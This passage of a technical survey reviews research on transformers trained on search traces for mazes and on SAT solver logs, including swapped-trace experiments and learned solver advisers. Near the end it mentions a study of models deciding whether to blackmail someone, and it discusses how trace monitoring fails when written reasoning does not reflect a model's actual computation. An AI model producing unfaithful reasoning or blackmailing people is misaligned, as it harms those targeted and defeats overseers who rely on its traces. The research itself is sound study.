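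When it wrote out a trace, Dualformer found a shortest path in 97.6% of 30-by-30 mazes, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on complete traces. Its traces averaged 854 tokens, and the other model's averaged 1,538. Dualformer's were shorter partly because most of its training traces had missing lines, so the difference in length doesn't measure how much less it searched. When the network leaves out the costs, it has to use its forward passes to recompute the sums that A* compares, or choose its next line some other way.

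Without writing a trace, Dualformer found a shortest path in 80.0% of the same mazes, compared with 30.0% for the solution-only model of the same size, even though only about one in 20 of Dualformer's training examples omitted the trace. Training on traces therefore improved the paths the network produced without them. Perhaps it learned to represent distances or connections between cells that also help when it answers directly. Variety may explain some of the gain, since Dualformer found an average of 18 different correct paths per maze and the solution-only model found fewer than two. Training on a mix of complete traces and bare solutions worked less well, whether or not the model wrote a trace, so the partial traces also helped.

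Dualformer failed on some mazes that A* can solve. Su and colleagues trained a version on 20-by-20 mazes with 30% to 50% walls, and it solved every test maze in that range. When 10% or 20% of the cells were walls, it solved none of the 50 mazes at either density, even with 64 attempts. With 60% walls, it solved 72% of the mazes. Su and colleagues suspect that the list of walls in the prompt was too short for the network to generalise. Open mazes also have many equally short routes, which can make the frontier larger than any in the training data. Whatever the cause, the network had not learned a procedure as general as A*, which works the same way at any density of walls.

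The success of incomplete traces also raises doubts about whether the content of a trace matters at all. In *Beyond Semantics*, networks trained on traces swapped between mazes performed about as well as those trained on correct traces.

### How many layers one step of search needs

If the text records the search, the network needs only enough layers to choose the next step. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves how few layers can be enough. In its setting, an agent explores an unknown tree. Whenever the agent visits a state, the environment reveals that state's children and a noisy estimate of the state's value, and the agent chooses an unvisited state to visit next.

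One of the strategies they studied always picks an unvisited state whose parent has the highest value. Their transformer carries out each step of this strategy in three layers:

1. The first layer marks which states in the text the agent has visited and which the environment has only listed as children.
2. The second layer picks out the unvisited states and gives each one its parent's value.
3. The third layer selects the state with the highest value.

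The number of layers doesn't grow with the number of unvisited states, because attention can compare them all at once. Strategies that start from the root and choose a branch at every level, including the UCT rule used in Monte Carlo tree search, need 12 layers and have to write out the path they take. The list of numbers that represents each token has to grow with the search. For 50 steps in a tree with two branches at each state, it needs 110 numbers for the simpler strategies and 726 for those that start from the root.

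Like the constructions for graph problems, these proofs do not show whether training would find the weights. They also assume a simplified transformer whose attention selects single tokens instead of averaging over many. Kim and colleagues therefore trained ordinary eight-layer transformers on 14,000 traces from the same strategies.

The trained networks found rewards about as often as their teachers. But only the networks trained on the simpler strategies assigned probabilities to each next step that were close to their teachers'. Those trained to choose a path from the root differed much more. Kim and colleagues give two reasons. Some of these strategies choose at random between options whose order hardly matters. The training traces also left out the path from the root, so the network had to work through the whole path in one forward pass. Similar results are therefore weak evidence that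 a network follows its teacher's procedure, and the details included in a trace affect how closely the network can follow it.

### A network that controls an external stack

Writing out the whole search takes many tokens. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models solve mazes shown as images by translating them into text and writing out a brute-force search. On the hardest 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting solved four of ten. On the longest paths, it reached its token limit and returned the answer that the goal was unreachable.

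A long log can also make errors more likely. *Planning with Transformers* models planning as a long series of steps, where ε is the probability of an error at each step and c is the highest probability of recovering from one. The long-run probability of failure is then at least

1 − c / (c + ε).

If c is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the minimum probability of failure is about 9%. The researchers prove that, in their model, ε rises toward the error rate of random guessing as irrelevant text accumulates. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, that would raise that minimum to 99%. These limits apply to endless runs, but the trace-trained maze models wrote thousands of correct tokens before any such effect became serious.

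The researchers solve this by keeping the record outside the network in a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. This suits depth-first search, which always continues from the newest unexplored state. At each step, an ordinary program takes the top item, which describes the maze and the current position, and gives it to the network. The network writes a new item for each cell that the search can enter next, and the program puts these items on the stack. At a dead end, the network writes no new items, so the program next takes the most recent alternative from the stack. The network never receives the earlier steps, so its input stays about the same length.

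The researchers trained one network on mazes of three sizes and tested it on 15 new mazes of each size, with ten pairs of start and goal cells per maze.

| Maze size | Average states generated per search | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11 | 26 | 100% |
| 21 × 21 | 107 | 100% |
| 31 × 31 | 242 | 99.33% |

Only one of the 450 searches failed. Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model about 778 times as large, failed every search when it controlled the same stack, usually at the first step. It also failed when it planned in ordinary text. Qwen received at most one example of the format, so the comparison shows the value of training on the task more than any limit of large models.

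The mazes had no loops, so the search could not return to a cell by another route and didn't need a closed set like A*'s. Depth-first search also doesn't estimate which branch is better. The stack stores the alternatives and determines when to return to them, so the network only has to recognise open cells and write down the resulting positions. The complete system searches, but the network doesn't have to look ahead or compare outcomes. A* would require more, because its next state can be anywhere on the frontier and is chosen by comparing costs. The researchers have left such algorithms for future work.

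## Does the written trace produce the answer?

A trace-trained model writes a log that looks like A*'s, followed by a path that is often correct. The conclusion that the network ran the search and took the path from its log combines three separate claims: that the log is a valid run of A*, that the path depends on what the log contains, and that trace-trained models outperform solution-only ones because they trained on valid logs. A network could, for example, copy A* perfectly and then work out the path from the list of walls without using the log.

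### Replaying the trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Karthik Valmeekam, Vardhan Palod and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Every training example contained a maze, A*'s log in Lehnert and colleagues' notation, and the path. One network trained on mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. Another trained on mazes like Searchformer's, which have randomly placed walls and can contain loops.

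The researchers checked the networks' traces with a program that replays them line by line and keeps its own frontier and closed set. A single mistake makes the whole trace invalid. Each "create" line must name a free cell next to the one closed last, and each "close" line must name a cell on the frontier. The trace must continue until it closes the goal, and the final path must match the one the trace leads to.

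In Lehnert and colleagues' small maze, "create 1 2" would fail because that cell is a wall. Closing (1,0) immediately after the start would fail because that cell isn't on the frontier yet. Closing (1,1) before (0,0) would rightly pass because A* could break that tie either way. But the paper's list of errors omits closing a cell when another on the frontier has a lower sum, so a trace could pass without following the rule that distinguishes A* from other searches.

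The network trained on Wilson mazes found a correct path in 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid trace. The network trained on Searchformer-style mazes found a correct path in 56.2%, and 81.1% of those followed a valid trace. A path counted as correct if it reached the goal without entering a wall, even if it wasn't the shortest. The paper also reports a second run of the Searchformer-style training from a different random start. The validity figures for this run are all slightly lower than the accuracies, so they are probably shares of all mazes rather than of correct paths. If so, between 91% and 98% of the correct paths followed a valid trace.

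Correct paths followed valid traces less often on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, a network was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* logs had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, it found a correct path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of these paths followed a valid trace. On 500 mazes whose A* logs had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path only 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of these paths followed a valid trace. The remaining correct paths, about 39, followed an invalid trace.

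Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the network learned the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism. Their measure is strict, though, because a single error makes the whole trace invalid. A trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 lines, and if each line had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, only 45% of such traces would be valid. Many traces also fail because a line is malformed rather than because it describes an impossible step. Malformed lines account for 62% of the Wilson-trained network's invalid traces across all the test mazes, including those it didn't solve.

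In 8.2% of the Wilson-trained network's responses and 6.7% of the Searchformer-style network's, the log was a proper search that reached the goal, but the network then wrote a different path from the one in the log. It either copied the path wrongly or didn't take it from the log.

### Traces from other mazes

To test whether the content of the traces matters, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled them among the training examples, so that each maze kept its own correct path but received the A* log of an unrelated maze. The table shows how often networks found a correct path after training on solutions alone, with the right traces, and with shuffled traces. The caves, generated by a random walk, contain loops, unlike the Kruskal and depth-first mazes.

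| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Right traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Wilson | Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Wilson | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Wilson | Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style | Wilson | not reported | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Searchformer-style | Kruskal | not reported | 44.6% | 51.0% |
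| Searchformer-style | Depth-first | not reported | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Searchformer-style | Caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer-style | Searchformer-style | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace and usually began from the wrong cell. Yet they did about as well as the networks trained on the right traces, and much better on caves. Repeating the Searchformer-style training from another random start gave a similar result, with 87.8% of caves solved after training on swapped traces and 66.3% after training on the right ones.

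In these mazes, a network can get the benefit of training on traces even if the traces describe the wrong maze. But a network trained on the right traces may still rely on them. Swapped traces don't help to predict the path, so a network trained on them learns not to use them. The right traces contain the whole path, and a network that learns to copy the path from the trace will fail when the trace contains an error. This could explain why the right traces led to lower accuracy, although nobody has tested it.

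Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell, but it recovered when they swapped all of them. They infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

The results with partial swapping also suggest that networks use valid traces when these are common enough. With half the traces swapped, 61.8% of the paths were correct and 81.2% of those followed a valid trace, so 50% of all responses had both a valid trace and a correct path. The network probably wrote valid traces only about half the time, since half of its training traces belonged to other mazes. If so, almost all valid traces were followed by a correct path, compared with fewer than a quarter of invalid ones. With three quarters of the traces swapped, the same estimate gives 73% for valid traces and 56% for invalid ones, which would make sense if the network relied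 less on traces that were usually about another maze.

A test with a pre-trained language model also suggests that the content of the traces matters. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with A*'s steps written as English sentences. On depth-first mazes, the model solved 99.3% after training on the correct traces, 78.2% after training on solutions alone and 76.6% after training on swapped traces. Training on swapped traces gave worse results than training on solutions alone on four of the five kinds of maze. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on swapped traces far outperformed the original Qwen model. But that comparison mostly measures the benefit of training on mazes at all.

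### Reinforcement learning and trace length

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the maze networks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a network generates several responses to each problem and learns to favour those that score best. They scored only the path. The Searchformer-style network's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson-trained network improved from 79.9% to 89.6% without a drop in trace validity. The networks trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on Searchformer-style ones.

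In the network whose traces got worse, the most common error by the end was closing a cell that wasn't on the frontier. A network could produce this error by leaving out "create" lines while still exploring sensible cells. The drop in validity may therefore reflect omitted lines as well as worse searches. Searchformer's shorter traces might also partly reflect omitted lines.

Trace length is another possible sign that a network is running the search, because A* produces a longer trace when it has to explore more. On new Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between the lengths of the Wilson-trained network's traces and A*'s was 0.98. On Searchformer-style mazes, it was 0.02. In *Performative Thinking?*, the same group tested the network on 100 grids in which the start and goal lay in open space. The network solved only five, and on many it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

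The researchers conclude that trace length doesn't reflect difficulty, but their results support this only for unfamiliar mazes. The Wilson-trained network solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes, so its trace lengths there come from failed attempts and are little evidence of how it works when it succeeds.

### Why an unrelated trace might help

Writing a trace gives a network thousands of extra forward passes before it has to produce the path. Even if the words describe another maze, the internal states at those positions can hold partial results about the right one, just as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network stored partial routes at commas. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable text, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites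 work by Nolte and colleagues, who found that a transformer encoded a maze's connections in the state of a single token.

Swapped traces may also help during training. They still show which cells are neighbours and how distances change from one cell to the next, while a solution-only model has to learn this from short paths. Predicting so much other text may also regularise the network by making it harder to memorise which path belongs to which maze. Dualformer's results fit this explanation, because training on traces improved its paths even when it wrote no trace. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a network on meaningless filler of the same length, or by making a network trained on swapped traces answer immediately. The maze experiments included neither test.

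Irrelevant traces don't help on every task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 124 million parameters on generated arithmetic problems with up to 15 operations, in which some quantities depend on others. A typical solution calculates the number of organs in each manatee, then multiplies it by the number of manatees in a marsh. For some networks, the researchers scrambled the words at the start of each trace and left the rest intact.

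| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A program that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the networks trained on swapped traces could hardly do the longer problems. They did slightly worse than networks trained without traces, which had no extra tokens to compute with. Mazes may have given a different result because a network can work out separate stretches of a route in parallel and join them, as Saparov and colleagues' network did. In a long calculation, each result depends on earlier ones, and a trace lets the network write those earlier results down.

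The scrambled traces also show why validity is a poor measure of usefulness. The network trained with 10% scrambling was as accurate as the one trained on valid traces, even though none of its traces passed the checker. Most of each trace was still a readable calculation. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly reports that a language model can improve when trained on traces that end in wrong answers, perhaps because many of their steps are correct.

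### Editing the text midway

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a trace by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing four versions of the trace for the same problem: the model's own, a correct one, one with a small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If only the small error changes the answer, the model uses the trace's content and not just the extra computation. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the training traces but did not edit traces as the trained networks wrote them.

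Tests on other tasks suggest that the answer depends on the trace more for some problems than for others. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) finds a clear causal chain through the trace in a task that requires looking up one fact and then using it to look up another. It finds no clear link between particular tokens and the answer in comparing and sorting, which the network could also learn without traces.

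Editing the trace can also understate its influence on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied language models that had to decide whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten changes to their reasoning had little effect on the decision, but replacing a sentence with another that the model generated at that point sometimes had a large effect. The paper suggests that the model corrects handwritten changes because they look out of place.

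Small path-finding networks allow a cleaner test. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained one-layer transformers to write paths through a fixed graph, which the networks had to learn from examples. About half of the training sequences started with a valid path, followed by one step between two nodes with no edge between them and then an "abort" token. Only the abort token counted toward the loss on these sequences, so the networks learned to recognise a bad step without learning to make one.

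Recognising a bad step requires considering both of its nodes together. Suppose the graph has edges from p to i and from p′ to i′, but none from p to i′ or from p′ to i. If a network scored each step by adding one number for each node, then

[f(p) + g(i)] + [f(p′) + g(i′)] = [f(p) + g(i′)] + [f(p′) + g(i)].

The valid steps would have the same total score as the invalid ones, so no cut-off could separate them. Feng and colleagues show how a transformer can solve this. Attention retrieves the list of nodes that the previous node p leads to. For every node v, a unit in the feed-forward step then computes

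max(0, [i = v] + A(p, v) − 1),

where i is the current node, [i = v] is 1 if i is v and 0 otherwise, and A(p, v) is 1 if there is an edge from p to v and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 only if the path has just moved to v along a real edge, and this output suppresses the abort token.

The trained networks seem to work in a similar way. After an invalid step, networks trained on graphs of 300 nodes gave the abort token a 98.7% probability. When the researchers replaced the previous node in the text with one that made the steps valid, the probability fell to 0.1%. Blocking attention to the previous node instead lowered it to 0.8%. Editing one written step therefore changed the next output as a correct check of the steps would.

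Feng and colleagues also used the abort token to improve planning. Whenever the network wrote the token, an ordinary program discarded the attempt and started again. In mazes, this raised the share of valid paths by 9.3 percentage points and reduced the share of returned paths that crossed walls from 22.5% to 13.7%. At least a fifth of the paths still ended in the wrong place, because the networks had learned to detect illegal steps but not a wrong destination. On Countdown, the gain was 8.2 points, but each puzzle took 3.7 attempts instead of 1.1.

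### The current state and the history behind it

A network can depend on its trace without using it as a search algorithm would. A search's options from a given state are the same whichever route it took there, so the decision to continue or back up should depend only on the state. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this with six-layer transformers trained on 5,000 logs of a solver for logic formulas with 50 variables. Before each decision, an ordinary program worked out the consequences of the choices so far and wrote the current state, including any contradiction, into the text. The network then had to choose the next assignment or back up.

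The transformers chose the same action in only 71% of 28,420 pairs of texts that had the same current state but different earlier steps. Deleting the earlier steps reduced the share of formulas solved from 16.5% to 4.8%, about the same as with random choices. The current state contained enough information, since a simple network that received only that state's features solved 99.2%. The transformers had learned to use patterns in the earlier steps that the solver doesn't need.

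Phua and colleagues corrected this by blocking attention from each decision to earlier ones, without changing the training data. The resulting networks solved 93.4% of the formulas when the earlier steps were absent, but only 28.9% with the full log in the text. The researchers attribute the lower score to logs that ran past the positions covered in training. Deleting random parts of the log during training didn't have the same effect as blocking attention.

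They also found that ordinary logs of a depth-first search spread the record of a node's visited children over many lines, though the network needs that information to continue the search. If the network finds each item independently with probability r, it finds all k of them with probability rᵏ. At 99% per item, the chance of finding them all is 90% for 10 children but only 37% for 100. Listing the visited children next to the current decision solved the problem. The A* logs in the maze experiments also spread the frontier over hundreds of lines, which may be one reason the networks sometimes closed cells that weren't on it.

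### The dispute over reasoning traces

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop describing the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning or thinking. They accept that this text improves accuracy, but they think that any meaning it has for a reader may be accidental. They suggest viewing it as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T and added text PA, all that matters is that

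P(the model solves T after reading T and PA) > P(the model solves T after reading T alone),

and PA doesn't have to be readable for this to hold. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to jog one's memory.

Their concern is partly practical. In an experiment by the same group, people who saw a model's trace were more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong, so they recommend checking solutions independently instead of judging them by the traces. But some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They count Dualformer as a success with wrong traces, although the lines that remained after the deletions were still true of the maze.

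Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this kind of scepticism. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read the reasoning behind its solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. However, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of that reasoning, not the original text. Bubeck also dismissed experiments by Apple in which reasoning models failed on harder puzzles, attributing the failures to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. That objection doesn't apply to the maze networks, which the researchers trained from scratch.

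*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that the written tokens are an important part of the process that produces the answer and can sometimes be read as logical steps, but don't faithfully explain the computation. This fits the experiments better than either extreme. Feng and colleagues' networks used the previous step correctly, while Phua and colleagues' networks responded to history that should have made no difference.

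The disagreement matters for AI safety because some developers monitor models by reading their traces. Valmeekam and colleagues think it unwise to rely on this where safety is critical. Puduppully and colleagues accept that such monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect, but warn that traces may become less reliable on unfamiliar problems. They trained a network on arithmetic problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. When the network answered correctly, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time on 15-operation problems and 31.6% of the time on 23-operation problems.

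## Learning Boolean satisfiability from solver traces

Logic solvers' traces are easier to check than A*'s because every line is either an explicit assumption or a consequence of the formula and earlier lines. Solving also divides cleanly into choosing what to assume and working out what follows. Researchers have trained some networks to do both steps and others to only choose assumptions.

### Two solvers on one formula

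The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause of a formula. Clauses work as in 2-SAT, except that they can contain any number of literals (variables or their negations). In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula in time that grows polynomially with the formula's size.

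Solvers avoid a lot of guessing through unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Setting it may leave other clauses with only one unassigned literal, so the solver repeats the step until it can infer nothing more or reaches a conflict, where every literal in some clause is false.

DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is the older of the two main solver families. A DPLL solver decides on a value for an open variable, propagates, and decides again. When it reaches a conflict, it backtracks to its latest decision and reverses it. A conflict with no decision left to reverse proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which also works out the reason for each conflict and adds it to the formula as a new clause. A CDCL solver can then jump back over several decisions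 at once.

Take a formula with four clauses: (x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

| Step | DPLL | CDCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides that x₁ is true | Decides that x₁ is true |
| 2 | Clause 2 makes x₂ true | Clause 2 makes x₂ true |
| 3 | Clause 3 makes x₃ true, and clause 4 fails | Clause 3 makes x₃ true, and clause 4 fails |
| 4 | Backtracks and makes x₁ false | Learns (not x₂), undoes the decision and makes x₂ false |
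| 5 | Clause 1 makes x₂ true | Clause 1 makes x₁ true |
| 6 | Clause 3 makes x₃ true, and clause 4 fails | Clause 2 fails |
| 7 | Has no decision to reverse: unsatisfiable | Has no decision to undo: unsatisfiable |

At the first conflict, clause 4 fails because x₂ and x₃ are both true, and x₃ is true only because clause 3 forces it to be true when x₂ is. Combining the two clauses eliminates x₃ and leaves the learned clause (not x₂). The contradiction doesn't depend on x₁, but DPLL reverses x₁ anyway and reaches the same contradiction. DPLL and CDCL both reach two conflicts on this formula. In a larger formula, DPLL could repeat the contradiction in every branch that makes x₂ true, while the learned clause rules it out permanently.

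### A transformer that writes DPLL steps

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, designed a transformer that decides 3-SAT by writing out a DPLL run. It puts the letter D before each decision. After a conflict, it writes a backtracking mark and then restates the assignments that survive. For the small formula, its output would be

D 1 2 3 BackTrack −1 2 3 UNSAT

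where −1 means that x₁ is false. The text after the last backtracking mark always contains the whole current assignment, so the network doesn't have to assemble it from earlier attempts.

The network can check all the clauses in one forward pass. For a formula with p variables, it represents each clause C by a list E(C) of 2p numbers, with a 1 for every literal in the clause and a 0 for every other literal. A second list, N(A), has a 1 for every literal that the current assignment A has not made false. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives

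E(C) · N(A) = the number of literals in C that could still be true.

A count of 0 means a conflict, and a count of 1 means that the remaining literal must be true. Once x₁ and x₂ are true in the small formula, the counts for the four clauses are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so clause 3 requires x₃ to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false. When the network writes 3, the count for clause 4 drops to 0 and the network detects the conflict. Attention heads make these checks for all clauses in parallel.

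Pan and colleagues proved that, for any limits on the number of variables, p, and the number of clauses, there is a seven-layer transformer that decides whether any formula within those limits is satisfiable, using at most p · 2ᵖ⁺¹ tokens. For 20 variables, this bound is about 42 million tokens. On the random formulas they tested, the output never exceeded 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables, because propagation made most guesses unnecessary.

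The proof requires a separate network for each size limit. The number of parameters grows with p², and larger formulas also require more precise weights. The network reproduces DPLL's backtracking but doesn't learn clauses. As with the constructions for graph search, the proof doesn't show that training would find the weights. The researchers built one of these networks with a tool that translates ordinary array code into transformer weights. This network handles formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and it gave the right verdict on all 102,000 test formulas.

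### Networks trained on the same kind of trace

Pan and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters on traces in this format. They trained some on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and others on formulas with 11 to 15, using 500,000 formulas each.

The formulas came from three distributions. One was purely random, and another favoured certain variables and signs. The third consisted of pairs that differ in a single literal, which makes one formula satisfiable and the other not. All had about 4.26 clauses per variable, the ratio at which random 3-SAT formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. A network therefore couldn't predict satisfiability well by counting clauses, and almost no statistical shortcut would work on the pairs.

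For familiar numbers of variables, the networks gave the right verdict at least 99.1% of the time in every combination of training and test distributions. Pan and colleagues contrast this with earlier transformers that gave only a verdict, without a trace, and failed on new distributions of logic puzzles even when the number of propositions stayed the same. They report no comparison of their own with verdict-only models.

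The traces were less reliable than the verdicts. A trace counted as correct only if every token followed the rules of DPLL, though the network could choose any variable to decide on. The share of correct traces ranged from 86.1% to 99.4%. The lowest share came from a network trained on skewed formulas of 11 to 15 variables and tested on the closely matched pairs. Its verdicts were still right 99.8% of the time, so about 14% of its runs contained an error but reached the right verdict. The researchers didn't test whether traces from the wrong formulas would have worked as well, as mismatched traces did in mazes.

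### Why more variables are harder

Accuracy fell sharply when formulas had more variables than those in training. A transformer's steps can become less reliable on larger formulas, whereas a conventional solver needs more time but keeps each step correct because it applies the same code to every clause.

One reason is that attention divides a fixed total among everything it compares. Suppose a head has to pick out one false clause among n others and gives it a score that is higher by g. The false clause then receives a share of

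1 / (1 + n · e⁻ᵍ).

If g is 4, the share is 57% in a formula with 43 clauses (typical for 10 variables) and 39% in one with 85 clauses (typical for 20). Larger weights can increase g, but training on small formulas does little to raise it above what those formulas require. When Pan and colleagues reduced the corresponding setting in their constructed network, its accuracy fell most on formulas with many variables. They didn't examine how the trained networks check clauses, so dilution of attention is only a possible explanation for the failure.

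Position may also matter. A formula with 10 variables takes up about 170 tokens and one with 20 about 340, so the network has to connect clauses and assignments over distances that didn't occur in training. Unfamiliar variable names can't be the cause, because the researchers renamed variables at random and every name up to 20 appeared in training. Lack of space is also an unlikely cause, since the networks could process 850 tokens, enough for a 20-variable formula and the longest run of the constructed network.

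### Advising a solver on what to assume

A network that carries out the whole search can reach a wrong answer through one bad step. If the network only suggests decisions to a CDCL solver, a bad suggestion cannot make the answer wrong, because each decision is an assumption that the solver can reverse. The solver still propagates, learns clauses and determines whether the formula is satisfiable, so the network can affect only how long the solver takes.

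Solvers usually choose variables with a rule such as VSIDS, which raises a variable's score when it appears in a learned clause and gradually lowers old scores. In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019), the NeuroCore network predicts which variables belong to a core, a subset of clauses that cannot all be satisfied at once. The solver MiniSat solved 10% more problems from the 2018 SAT Competition within the time limit when it periodically used these predictions. A solver makes tens of thousands of assignments per second, while one call to the network can take seconds on an industrial problem, so frequent calls would take more time than they save.

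In *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called ImitSAT to imitate decisions from MiniSat's runs. They first removed every decision that the solver later undid. In one example, MiniSat makes x₄ and then x₃ true, meets two conflicts, makes x₄ false, and finds a solution after making x₁ and x₂ true. The edited run, which they call a KeyTrace, keeps only the assignment of x₄ to false, the decisions on x₁ and x₂, and whatever follows from them.

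When MiniSat replayed KeyTraces on the same formulas, which had 61 to 100 variables, the average number of conflicts dropped from 72 to 0.1. The solver also needed only 4% as much propagation, which takes up about 89% of its time. ImitSAT learns to predict each decision in a KeyTrace from the formula and the earlier part of the KeyTrace, using the usual imitation loss.

All 4.7 million training formulas were satisfiable, so the surviving decisions belong to the solution MiniSat eventually found. ImitSAT therefore learns to predict parts of a solution rather than how MiniSat made decisions during its search.

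In use, ImitSAT suggests only the first three or five decisions, and VSIDS makes the rest. VSIDS also takes over whenever ImitSAT suggests a variable that already has a value. The suggestions help more when they come earlier. On formulas with 100 variables, three suggestions at the start reduced the median number of propagations to 76% of MiniSat's, compared with 87% when they came after three VSIDS decisions.

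The table compares ImitSAT with two other learned advisers and with replaying the KeyTrace, which requires solving the formula first. Graph-Q-SAT was trained by reinforcement learning and also advises three times, while SATformer adjusts the VSIDS scores once before the search. The figures are median propagation counts on random formulas, relative to MiniSat's, so lower is better.

| Guidance | 5–15 variables | 16–30 | 31–60 | 61–100 |
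|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyTrace replay | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Graph-Q-SAT | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| SATformer | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ImitSAT | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The savings in time were smaller. On 50 of the hardest test formulas in each size range, ImitSAT was slower than MiniSat for 16 to 30 variables (0.85 seconds against 0.53) but took 5% less time for 61 to 100 (6.11 seconds against 6.44). Even this gain may overstate the benefit, because Zhang and colleagues used a version of MiniSat rewritten in Python. With a faster solver, the same calls to the network would take up a larger share of the running time.

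### Learning from what each decision leads to

A KeyTrace shows that a series of decisions worked, but not whether another choice would have worked better. To test alternatives in *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) stopped the CDCL solver CaDiCaL at up to six points in each training run. At each point, they tried both values of up to eight variables. For each option, they reconstructed the solver's state, imposed the decision and let the solver continue up to a limit.

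An option ranks higher if its run finishes and the other's doesn't. Between two finished runs, it ranks higher if it needs no more conflicts, propagations, decisions or restarts, and fewer of at least one. Suppose one option needs 40 conflicts and 900 propagations and another needs 55 and 1,200, with the other counts equal. The first ranks higher, but if the second needed only 800 propagations, this rule would leave them unranked. A third rule favours runs that reach a verdict more directly. The researchers discard a comparison when the rules disagree. Their network gives each option a score s and learns from the loss

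log(1 + e^(−(s_better − s_worse))),

which is 0.13 when the better option leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The network also learns to imitate CaDiCaL's own choice, but only where no tested alternative ranked higher.

Sun and colleagues tested SAT-ACT on three families of formulas with 40 to 200 variables, half of them unsatisfiable. SR formulas are random, while CA and PS formulas have more structure. The table shows the change in total propagations compared with CaDiCaL alone. RLAF learned from the results of whole runs. It and SATformer guide the solver once, before the search, while the other methods guide it up to five times.

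| Guidance | SR | CA | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore | −39.3% | −5.3% | −20.8% |
| Graph-Q-SAT | −24.0% | −4.5% | −3.4% |
| SATformer | −13.0% | −9.2% | −13.0% |
| ImitSAT | −0.4% | +2.8% | −2.2% |
| RLAF | −27.1% | −21.4% | −18.6% |
| SAT-ACT, imitating CaDiCaL only | −31.9% | −5.4% | −13.4% |
| SAT-ACT | −41.6% | −18.6% | −42.4% |

ImitSAT's lack of effect here conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' tests on CaDiCaL, in which three suggestions lowered the median number of propagations by 26% to 37% on random formulas. Sun and colleagues suspect that ImitSAT has trouble with long inputs. The test formulas were also larger on average than ImitSAT's training formulas, and half of them were unsatisfiable, so they had no solution for it to predict. The lack of a solution can't be the whole explanation, because ImitSAT cut propagations by 58% on one unsatisfiable family in Zhang and colleagues'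 tests, though that family seems to have contained only about four formulas.

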